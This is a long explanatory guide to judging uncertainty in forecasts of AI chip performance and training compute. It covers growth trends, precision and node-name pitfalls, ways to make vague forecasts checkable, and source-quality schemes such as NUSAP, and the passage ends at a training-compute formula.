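# How to assess uncertainty in forecasts of computing hardware and AI compute

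## What hardware and compute forecasts predict

A forecast of computing hardware estimates how fast, efficient or plentiful computer chips will be. A forecast of AI compute estimates how much arithmetic companies will be able to use to train and run AI models. The unit in both cases is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a machine does per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model.

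Power companies and data-centre builders need hardware and compute forecasts because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a page of measurements that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Lawmakers need them because some rules start to apply at a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI notes that the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The number of models these rules cover will therefore depend on how fast training compute grows.

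The best-known hardware forecast concerns transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He projected the same pace for at least another decade, which would put about 65,000 components on one chip by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast, predicting that the number would double every year until about 1980 and roughly every two years after that, or 41% growth a year. "Moore's law" now usually means the two-year version. It describes the industry's past progress, and no physical principle guarantees it.

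People often misquote the doubling period as 18 months. That figure comes from Intel's David House, who predicted in 1975 that chip *performance* would double that fast. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 32, while doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 100. House also relied on power per unit of chip area staying constant as transistors shrank, which stopped happening in the mid-2000s.

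### From transistor to training run

A chip's speed depends on how many transistors it has and on how designers use them. It depends heavily on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput. The common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits (FP32) to 8 or 4. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits (FP16), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). That is about 15 times its speed at FP32, far more than the rule of thumb would give, because the H100 also has special circuits for multiplying matrices.

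TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on three makers of memory and one maker of lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024. A developer uses some share of such chips in a single training run, which lasts weeks or months. The chips never run at peak speed the whole time, because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, between 20% and 70% for AI training.

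Training compute is the product of all these factors:

*training compute = (transistors per chip × peak FLOP/s per transistor) × (chips built × share used in the run) × utilisation × running time*

The first bracket is simply the peak FLOP/s of one chip, and the second is the number of chips in the run. Take 5,000 H100s, or 0.6% of what Nvidia sold in that one quarter, running for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

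*9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 5,000 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The run crosses the EU threshold, but if utilisation is 20%, the total falls to 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the model stays under it. At 70%, the total is 2.7 × 10²⁵. An outsider who knew the exact chip count and the dates, but not the utilisation, could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Developers can also use more chips to train a model in less time, or fewer chips over a longer time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in two weeks, and Epoch AI calculates that the same run would take under two hours on Colossus, xAI's supercomputer.

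Because training compute is a product of several factors, its growth can be divided among them. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year (10th to 90th percentile: 1.50 to 1.91), running time 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) and FLOP/s per chip 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48). Training compute grew 4.17× a year (3.74 to 4.62), but the three factors multiply to only 3.65×. Epoch attributes the gap to not knowing all three numbers for every model. It left out utilisation because it had estimates for just 22 models, from which it tentatively put growth at about 1.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 27% of the growth, so even a perfect forecast of chip performance would cover only about a quarter of it.

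### Ceilings, trends and build-outs

The remaining three quarters depend on budgets, construction and patience. Forecasts in this field are therefore claims of different types, and evidence that would refute one may not affect another.

A physical ceiling is a value that no device of a stated kind can exceed, whatever anyone spends. Chip fabrication already works at close to the scale of individual atoms, and nobody can make a part thinner than one atom. Reductions in precision also have a limit, because a number needs at least one bit. From 4 bits, only two more halvings remain, worth a factor of about four by the rule of thumb above. One working device beyond the ceiling would refute the forecast, but slow progress would not, because the forecast gives no date for reaching the ceiling. The forecast needs to state the kind of device because a laboratory device may pass a limit that still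 holds for mass production. In 2012 a team at the University of New South Wales built a working transistor from a single atom, which would refute a claim that no transistor can be that small but doesn't show what a factory can produce by the billion.

Moore's law is an engineering trend, meaning a rate of improvement that the forecaster expects to continue. A forecast of this kind fails if the measured rate falls outside the stated range over a period the forecaster must fix in advance. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Growth averaged 49% a year over the full three years, but anyone who judged the trend in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that it had ended.

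A forecast of an investment build-out predicts what companies will pay for and finish. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, meaning that its AI chips would together match the computing performance of 3.7 million H100s. This can be checked by a count on that date. Such a forecast can fail even if every chip works as designed, because a board cancels a project, a grid connection comes late or lenders pull back. Funding is already in question. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow within months.

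Many published forecasts multiply a trend in compute per dollar by growth in hardware investment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, combines gains in compute per dollar of about 1.5× a year with investment growth of about 2.5× a year. Six decades of history support the first figure, but only one decade supports the second. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ten more years of 2.5× growth would take that above $500 trillion a quarter, several times what the world now produces in a year. The report does allow for uncertainty about investment growth, but that uncertainty is not a reason to doubt the hardware trend, which has its own record.

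### Reading an error in orders of magnitude

Forecasters work with logarithms because these quantities are products of factors that grow by percentages. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and steady percentage growth into a straight line. It also makes a forecast ten times too high and one ten times too low count as errors of the same size. On an ordinary scale, the overestimate looks much larger, because an underestimate can never be off by more than 100%.

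A forecast's error in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, is log₁₀(forecast ÷ actual value). An error of 0.3 is a factor of two, 0.5 is a factor of about three, and 0.7 is a factor of five. A negative error means the forecast was too low. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's model Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.5 orders of magnitude above the 5,000-chip example.

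A forecast's error in orders of magnitude can be converted to years by dividing it by the yearly growth rate. Frontier training compute (the compute used to train the largest models of the day) grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a forecast that is 0.7 orders of magnitude too high predicts that level one year too early. Chip performance per dollar grows by only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, so the same error equals about four years.

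Small errors in a growth rate compound. Genewein and colleagues multiply their two factors by a third, 3× a year for more efficient algorithms, and get 11.25. They round this down to 10 and present the rounding as conservative. The difference hardly matters over one year, but over ten years it grows to a factor of 3.2, or half an order of magnitude.

Logarithms also offer a quick way to check published numbers, because the doubling time in years equals log 2 divided by the log of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years, but these figures are inconsistent. Growth of 40% a year doubles a quantity in 2.1 years, while doubling every 2.7 years takes growth of only 29% a year. Over a decade, efficiency would improve 29-fold at 40% a year but only 13-fold at 29% a year. According to the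 same overview, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. That is growth of 32% a year, which is closer to the slower rate, though two chips are weak evidence.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Measurement error is the gap between a recorded value and the true value of something that already exists. For example, Nvidia knows how many H100s and H200s it sold in the third quarter of 2024, but outsiders have to infer the number. Epoch AI's estimate is 790,000, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000, which means Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number is in that range. Better data would narrow the interval.

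Forecasters sometimes have no measurement of an input and must choose from a range of plausible values. Chip prices are one example, because large buyers negotiate in private. For the H100, the institute has used a release price of $34,000 in one place and $25,000 in its sales data, while its study of performance per dollar uses a price that falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. These figures do not all describe the same transaction, which is part of the difficulty. Using the highest price instead of the lowest lowers the chip's estimated performance per dollar by about a quarter.

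Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the calculation has the right form. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted several curves to the training compute of frontier models. A single steady exponential from 2010 gave growth of 5.3× a year (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). A curve that allowed for a slowdown around 2018 gave 4.2× a year for the recent period (3.6 to 4.9) when two unusually large game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were excluded, and 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) when they were included. The highest and lowest of these intervals do not overlap, because each assumes that its own curve is right. From the same starting point, five years of growth at 5.3× a year would lead to about ten times as much compute as growth at 3.3×.

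Studying past data cannot remove the uncertainty about what people will decide. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. In April, the US government extended its export controls to the H20. Spending fell to $1.9 billion in the second quarter and $0.2 billion in the third, and later that year the government partly loosened the rules. A forecaster who correctly predicted the chip's speed, price and production capacity could still have missed these changes in policy and spending.

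### Growth rates in late 2026

The newest figures for the main quantities are these:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | 90% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4× to 6× | since 2020 |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | none stated | since 2024 |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 3× | 7.6 months | none stated | 2025 |
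| Peak performance per AI chip | 1.6× | 1.5 years | none stated | since 2015 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.36× to 1.66× | since 2023 |

All five come from one institute, and Genewein and colleagues also use its data, so agreement between published growth rates is weaker confirmation than it looks. The interval for training compute is also wider than it may appear. Over five years, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at 4× a year and about 7,800 at 6× a year.

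The chips sold each quarter add to installed computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that installed capacity tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7×. An older estimate put growth in installed capacity since 2022 at 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period included 2023, when quarterly additions grew at a rate of about 6× a year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. As the effect of that surge fades, growth in installed capacity should slow towards the growth rate of new installations. The latest figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is 2.6× growth in computing capacity over a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown in sales, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

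The table also shows training compute growing faster than the capacity available for it. Longer runs explain part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The trend would reach that limit around 2027 (2025 to 2029). After that, training compute could keep growing 5× a year only if the number of chips per run, or the compute each chip delivers, grew faster.

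## Vague quantities and how to make them checkable

A claim is uncertain when it has one reading but nobody yet knows the value, and vague when it has several readings. Nvidia's H100 sales in a given quarter are uncertain to outsiders, but the company's shipping records would settle the number. The claim "AI chips will be ten times better by 2030" is vague, so two people could look up every chip on sale that year and still disagree about whether it had come true.

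A simple test for any forecast is whether two people who disagree about it could settle the matter from the same data. If they could, better evidence will bring them together, because they only disagree about a value. Otherwise they disagree about what the words mean, and evidence can't help. Adding a 90% interval can't help either, because an interval is a range for one quantity and the forecaster hasn't yet chosen which quantity to forecast.

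Many vague claims are harmless because all their readings lead to about the same number. A reader can test whether a claim is harmless by calculating the result under each reading and comparing the spread with the uncertainty the forecaster already admits. A spread of 10% hardly matters in a forecast that may be off by a factor of three.

### Six things to fix

"Ten times better" could mean speed, speed per dollar or speed per watt. In the table, it becomes a forecast about GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100.

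| Item | Left open | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "AI chips will be ten times better" | The fastest GPU on sale will reach 9.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times the H100's peak |
| Unit | Speed, speed per watt or speed per dollar | Peak FLOP/s of one packaged chip |
| Precision | Any | FP16, dense |
| Price basis | None | At most $40,000 in 2026 dollars, from a reseller's quote for a single unit |
| Date | "By 2030" | Delivered to a paying customer by 31 December 2029 |
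| Source of the answer | None | The manufacturer's datasheet, and resellers' quotes for the price |

A dense figure counts only the arithmetic the chip carries out. Manufacturers often also advertise a higher "sparse" figure, which includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

Without a stated precision, the forecast would nearly be true already. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 9.1 times the H100's figure, but the B200 figure is for FP4 and the H100 figure is for FP16. By the rule of thumb for precision, going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, so the B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast at the same precision. Growth rates depend on precision too. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2026 study by Del Sozzo and colleagues that found the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years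 at FP16 and every 1.67 years at FP32. Over ten years, these rates give factors of 127 and 63.

The choice of unit can change a trend just as much. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are faster. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI. Over the two years, that is 9-fold growth in gigawatts and about 16-fold growth in FLOP/s.

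A forecast of performance per dollar needs to specify which price it uses, since published prices differ even for a single chip such as the H100. A forecast with a date needs to specify which milestone it means. TSMC expects to start high-volume production of its A14 generation in late 2028, so the ramp-up will come in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The first wafers could then fulfill a forecast of "A14 chips by 2028" even if customers couldn't buy any chips by then. Agreeing in advance on the source that will settle the forecast also stops either side from picking the most convenient datasheet afterwards.

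### Node names and physical distances

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name looks like a length and used to be one. Engineers named a node after two features of about the same size: the length of a transistor's gate and the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest metal layer. They made both about 30% smaller with each generation. Shrinking a transistor's length and width by 30% roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit in the same space.

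In the mid-1990s the two features diverged. Transistors at the "130 nm" node, for example, had 70 nm gates. EDACafe (2020), citing people who wrote the industry's roadmap, describes how companies first named nodes after the average of the two features, then in some cases after the gate alone. Finally they just multiplied the previous node's name by 70%, so the name kept shrinking at the old rate whether or not the transistors did.

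Anyone who reads the names as lengths will expect the move from "3 nm" to "1 nm" to multiply density by nine. The roadmap, which the engineering association IEEE publishes, also gives physical distances. Its 2021 edition planned a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch (the full distance between neighbouring wires) of 24 nm for "3 nm" in 2022, and 42 nm by 16 nm for "1 nm" in 2027. *The Node Is Nonsense* cites Brian Cline, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, for the view that the product of these two pitches is a good estimate of the smallest possible area for a transistor. The two calculations are:

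*density gain from the names = (3 ÷ 1)² = 9*

*density gain from the pitches = (48 × 24) ÷ (42 × 16) = 1,152 ÷ 672 ≈ 1.7*

The names overstate the gain by a factor of 5.3, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Over the five years, the names imply growth of 55% a year, compared with 11% for the pitches and 41% for Moore's law.

Slides from imec, a Belgian research centre that plans chip technology with the large manufacturers, allow a second check. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* gives a gate pitch of 42–45 nm and a metal pitch of 20–22 nm for "2 nm", against 38–42 nm and 15–17 nm for A10, which is another name for "1 nm" (the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre). Density therefore rises by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, depending on where in the ranges the true values fall, whereas halving both pitches, as the names imply, would raise it by a factor of four.

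The names don't even rank processes reliably. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's 18A, nominally 1.8 nm, has a gate pitch of 50 nm, which is larger than the 45 nm of TSMC's older "3 nm" process. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, from All About Industries, points out that manufacturers have no common standard for these dimensions, so "2 nm" from three companies can mean three different sets of pitches. SemiWiki describes an earlier imec roadmap that had the same pitch ranges for "2 nm" and "1.5 nm".

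Replacing the name with a physical distance is a large improvement, but the forecaster still has to choose the distance. In imec's 2026 roadmap, which Tom's Hardware reports, the gate pitch stops shrinking for years while the height of a standard cell keeps falling. Standard cells are the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a chip. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a common stand-in for the area that logic takes up:

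| Node | Planned year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2, from pitch × height | Density relative to N2, from the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2 nm) | current | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 | 2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 | 4 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 | 8 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 | 16 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 | 44 |

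Between A10 and A5, the gate pitch doesn't shrink, and pitch times cell height improves by about 1.5×, but going by the node names, the gain would be 4×. The cells can keep getting shorter partly because of transistor stacking, which imec expects manufacturers to start using around A7. A forecaster who says transistors will stop shrinking in 2030 and one who says chips will keep getting denser may therefore both be right.

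IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) forecasts that chip area will "improve by 28%" from node to node, on average, across six nodes from 2020 to 2034. This could mean two things. If area shrinks by 28%, density rises 1.39× at each step and 5.2× over the five steps. If 28% more circuitry fits in the same area, density rises only 3.4× in total. The first reading is more likely, because the roadmap states its own target as a reduction in area. The roadmap's forecasts of physical pitches are unambiguous, so readers can easily see that a later edition moved the 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033.

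### A node name inside a forecasting model

In 2022 Epoch AI built a formal model of GPU speed that used node names as an input. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that the top GPUs will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The peak is clearly specified in FP32 FLOP/s and excludes the matrix circuits, or tensor cores.

The institute collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and looked for the features that best explained their speed. From 21 candidates it kept two. One is the number of cores, the units on a chip that do arithmetic side by side. The other is "process size", which is the number in the node's name. The fitted relation is:

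*log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)*

The number of cores and process size together explain 95.0% of the variation in the logarithm of speed, and the number of cores alone explains 93.6%. Process size therefore adds little to explaining past speeds, but it matters far more for forecasts because it determines when growth stops.

To project forward, Epoch AI fitted trends to the best GPUs of each period. Core counts rise along one of four trend lines, which the model picks at random, and process size falls until it reaches a floor:

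*process size in year t = the larger of (the trend in year t) and (the smallest possible size)*

The model also draws the floor at random, from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm, almost no weight below 0.7 nm and little above 3 nm. The lower boundary comes from a 2020 prototype transistor with a fin 0.7 nm wide, not much wider than a silicon atom. Once a simulated GPU reaches its floor, it can get faster only by dividing its transistors among more and smaller cores, until the cores reach a minimum number of transistors, which the model also draws at random. Epoch AI ran the simulation 1,000 times. The median path reached the floor in 2030 and the limit on cores in 2033, after which its speed stayed flat.

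The weak step in Epoch's model is the floor on process size. The floor is a physical length, set because no part of a transistor can be much thinner than an atom, but the trend that reaches it around 2030 is in node names, which companies can make as small as they like. On imec's roadmap, the name falls to 0.3 nm in 2038, less than half of Epoch's hard boundary, with the gates still 39 nm apart. Wccftech describes a roadmap that reaches 0.2 nm in 2043 and goes lower still by 2046, which as a length would be smaller than a silicon atom. IEEE's roadmap has projected gates about 12 nm long for a node named "0.5 nm". If process size is a label, the model gives no physical reason for miniaturisation to end around 2030.

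The modellers knew about the problem and wrote in an appendix that process size "seems to be a made-up term" for something related to transistor size. They kept it because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors in their data, and because they had very few GPUs with the newer fin-shaped transistors for fitting a separate trend. They also argued that one dimension may reach its limit while others can still shrink. These are fair reasons for using process size to describe chips from 2006 to 2021, but not for extrapolating it to 1.5 nm, because that relies on the old correlation in the range where the roadmaps show names and lengths diverging. Transistors per square millimetre would have been a safer input, and figures exist for many past nodes.

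The date could still turn out about right, since imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking at A10 in 2030 and IEEE expected pitches to level off around 2028. But the matching date gives little support to the reasoning behind the model, because imec expects gate pitch to stop at 42 nm, far larger than an atom, and density to keep rising afterwards.

At FP32, the H100 does about 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, two thirds of the lower end of Epoch's range. The B200 does 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nine times the upper end, but at FP4, so it doesn't count against the forecast. A flat FP32 record in the coming years would be only weak evidence for the forecast, because buyers of AI chips mostly pay for speed at low precision, and manufacturers could leave FP32 speed unchanged for that reason alone while transistors keep improving.

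The forecast also does poorly on the two-person test. Suppose a GPU with stacked transistors reaches 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2036. One person could say the forecast has failed, and the other could reply that it covers only the "current paradigm" and that Epoch AI explicitly left out gains from 3D chip designs. They could also disagree about whether several chips in one package count as one GPU, or how flat a plateau has to be. The result also depends on which GPUs are modeled. When Epoch AI ran the model for the median GPU instead of the top ones, the plateau came between 2032 and 2044, at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI called this result counterintuitive, because the physical limit should be the same for both, and said it trusted the version for top GPUs more.

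A checkable version could read: "No single GPU package on sale before 2036 will exceed 10¹⁵ dense FP32 FLOP/s outside its matrix circuits, according to its manufacturer's datasheet, whatever the arrangement of its transistors." This claim is stronger than the original, and the forecasters might not accept it. If they don't, rewriting the forecast has still revealed a limit on it that the headline range left unclear.

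### A forecast graded four years later

The writer Veedrac was more optimistic about transistors in 2021. According to Epoch AI's summary, Veedrac argued that density could probably still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether 3D stacking worked out. Four years later, Veedrac tried to grade the forecast claim by claim. These grades may be lenient because they are self-assigned, but they are less useful here than seeing which claims could be graded at all.

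Claims about a physical quantity were the easiest to check. Veedrac had called transistor scaling surprisingly robust, but the density of the densest chips had risen only about 35% since 2021, and manufacturers were promising just under 20% more density for on-chip memory at the "2 nm" generation. Veedrac concluded that the evidence was compatible with either view but favoured the view that Moore's law is running into trouble. The claim that DRAM, a computer's main memory, was no longer scaling could also be clearly settled, because DRAM density had kept doubling about once a decade, which was more than Veedrac had expected.

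Other claims could not be settled. Veedrac had written that speed on AI tasks should increase with transistor scaling. Speed increased enormously, but largely because designers had devoted more of each chip to matrix arithmetic, and Veedrac judged that this obscured any contribution from the transistors. Testing a claim about one cause requires separating its effect from those of other causes, which can't be done from total speed alone. Veedrac had also claimed that trends tend to stop suddenly. DRAM progress had slowed abruptly and then continued steadily at the lower rate, and nobody had defined whether this counts as stopping. The claim that 3D stacking could unlock orders of magnitude of further scaling had no date, so after four years it was still too early to judge.

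A prediction can specify the type of device, the date, the unit and the probabilities and still be hard to check. In response to the 2021 forecast, a reader gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times more operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about a hundred times more. Veedrac, who had claimed to be more pessimistic, wanted to settle the matter but found it hard because the prediction didn't say how many bits an operation should have, and chips had since moved much of their work to lower precision.

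Whether the prediction comes true depends on which reading is used. Veedrac asked the AI model Claude for an estimate and, with some irony about its reliability, reported a gain of about 2.9× at a fixed precision of 16 or 8 bits, on course for roughly 8× by 2028. That would fall just short of the predicted tenfold gain. If 16-bit operations at the start may be compared with 4-bit operations at the end, the rule of thumb adds another factor of four, for a total of 11.6×, and the prediction has already come true. Adding "at FP16" to the prediction in 2021 would have removed the ambiguity.

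### Computing capacity and inference capacity

Even an exact definition can be the wrong one for the question. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared all the AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the second quarter of 2026 with the stock a year earlier. Capacity had grown 2.6× in peak 8-bit operations, but 4.6× in agentic inference, which means running a finished model on long tasks with many steps.

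For the second figure the institute used a new index, which it introduced in Epoch AI's *Publications* as a comparison of AI hardware "beyond FLOP/s". According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Doing this well requires a lot of fast memory and fast links to other chips, as well as fast arithmetic. By this measure one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s, a far bigger lead than it has in peak 8-bit speed.

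The difference between the two growth rates comes mostly from the mix of chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up 50% of the stock's peak computing power (in FLOP/s) but about 73% of its inference capacity. Per unit of peak computing power, Blackwell chips therefore provide about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as the rest of the stock. As buyers switched to Blackwell, inference capacity grew faster than peak computing power.

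The 90% interval for the higher figure, 4.2× to 5.1×, excludes 2.6× by a wide margin. The interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped, but not the choice of measure, and neither figure is a mistake. Growth in FLOP/s is more relevant to forecasting how large a training run companies could attempt. The index is more relevant to forecasting how many AI agents could work at the same time, but only for requests of about that length.

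The index also measures what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked the index against an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half of the calculated throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The growth rate stays at 4.6× if every chip falls short by half, but it drops if only the newest systems do, because their software is less mature. The B300 and GB300 account for about 47% of inference capacity, so halving their contribution would lower growth to roughly 3.5×, assuming the stock a year earlier contained almost none of them. That change would be larger than the full width of the published interval.

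The 4.6× is also a poor guide to growth in later years. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is slower than the growth of the whole stock. Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should also improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2× per chip, whereas the GB300 improved on the H200 by 8×.

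## Judging inputs with weak or undisclosed sources

Even a forecast that defines every quantity exactly can depend on numbers that no outsider has measured. Google hasn't published the training compute of Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, and Nvidia rarely says how many chips of each type it sells. Forecasters fill these gaps with estimates, and other forecasters copy the estimates, often without their error ranges.

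### Following a number to its origin

A reader can trace a number by following each publication back to its source until they reach the original count, measurement or guess. It then matters who made it, how they made it, whether they gain from a high or low value, and which other reports draw on the same source.

In January 2026, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from the news site The Decoder, reported an estimate of the world's stock of AI chips. The figure came from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the two sources provide only one independent estimate. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's audited revenue by an average price that outsiders have to guess.

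Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database reports a "relative consensus" that H100s sold for the low to mid $20,000s by 2024 and 2025. It cites figures of about $24,000 that the research firm SemiAnalysis gave in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a range of $20,000 to $23,000 from the *Financial Times*. But the newspaper was quoting SemiAnalysis, so all four reports come from one firm. The best separate evidence is Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. That is $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded.

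A source's motive is also a good reason to check what it counted, but it doesn't show that the count is wrong. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000. The department runs the export controls meant to limit that number, so it benefits from a low figure. But Epoch AI suggests the figure may be low because the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

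Suppose five reports give the same figure, and each could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If their errors are independent, averaging them on a logarithmic scale divides the error by √5, from 0.48 orders of magnitude to 0.21, or a factor of 1.6. If all five repeat one leak, they share its error, so averaging them leaves the uncertainty at a factor of three.

### The NUSAP scheme

In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation that keeps a number's history attached to it. NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Numeral, unit and spread make up an ordinary figure with its error range. The assessment is an overall judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree grades how people produced it. For research results, Funtowicz and Ravetz used four criteria, each scored from 4 down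 to 0:

| Score | Theoretical structure | Data input | Peer acceptance | Colleague consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental data | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theory-based model | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low | Embryonic field |
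| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guesses | None | No opinion |

Nvidia's reported revenue would score about a 3 for data input, and an analyst's guess at a chip price a 1. Dividing the revenue by the price gives a chip count that is only as reliable as the price. Averaging the two scores to a 2 would hide this, so it is better to report them separately.

The original scheme doesn't say how much wider an error range should be when the pedigree is poor. Practitioners of life-cycle assessment, who add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, needed an answer because they use thousands of inputs that nobody has measured at the factory in question. In 1996 Bo Weidema and Marianne Wesnæs adapted the pedigree matrix for them, with five criteria scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The Swiss database ecoinvent then gave each score an uncertainty factor:

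| Criterion | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (measured or guessed) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Completeness of the sample | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Age of the data | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Match of region | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Match of technology | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

Leaving out a basic factor that depends on the type of input, the rule for combining them is:

*total factor = exp √( (ln U₁)² + (ln U₂)² + … + (ln U₅)² )*

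U₁ to U₅ are the factors for the five scores. Dividing the best estimate by the total factor gives the lower end of a 95% interval, and multiplying gives the upper end. An input that scores 3 on every criterion has a total factor of 1.26, so a price of $25,000 has a 95% interval of about $19,800 to $31,500.

Critics object that these factors are arbitrary. Experts chose them by judgement, and nothing about a "non-qualified estimate" makes it uncertain by a factor of 1.5 rather than 3. Widening the interval also leaves its centre unchanged, so it doesn't correct for a source that was biased in one direction.

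Defenders can reply that leaving the range unchanged is also arbitrary, because it amounts to choosing a factor of 1.00 for a badly sourced number. The factors can also be measured. In *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent* (2016), Andreas Ciroth and colleagues sorted existing data by score and compared the spread within each group.

The reply justifies the method but not the use of these factors for AI compute. Even the worst score on all five criteria gives a total factor of only 2.5, and many estimates of undisclosed training compute are less certain than that. Forecasters of compute need factors based on errors in their own field, and a few such errors are now on record.

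### Estimating undisclosed training compute

The best method, when a developer publishes enough, is to count operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this rule for language models:

*training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

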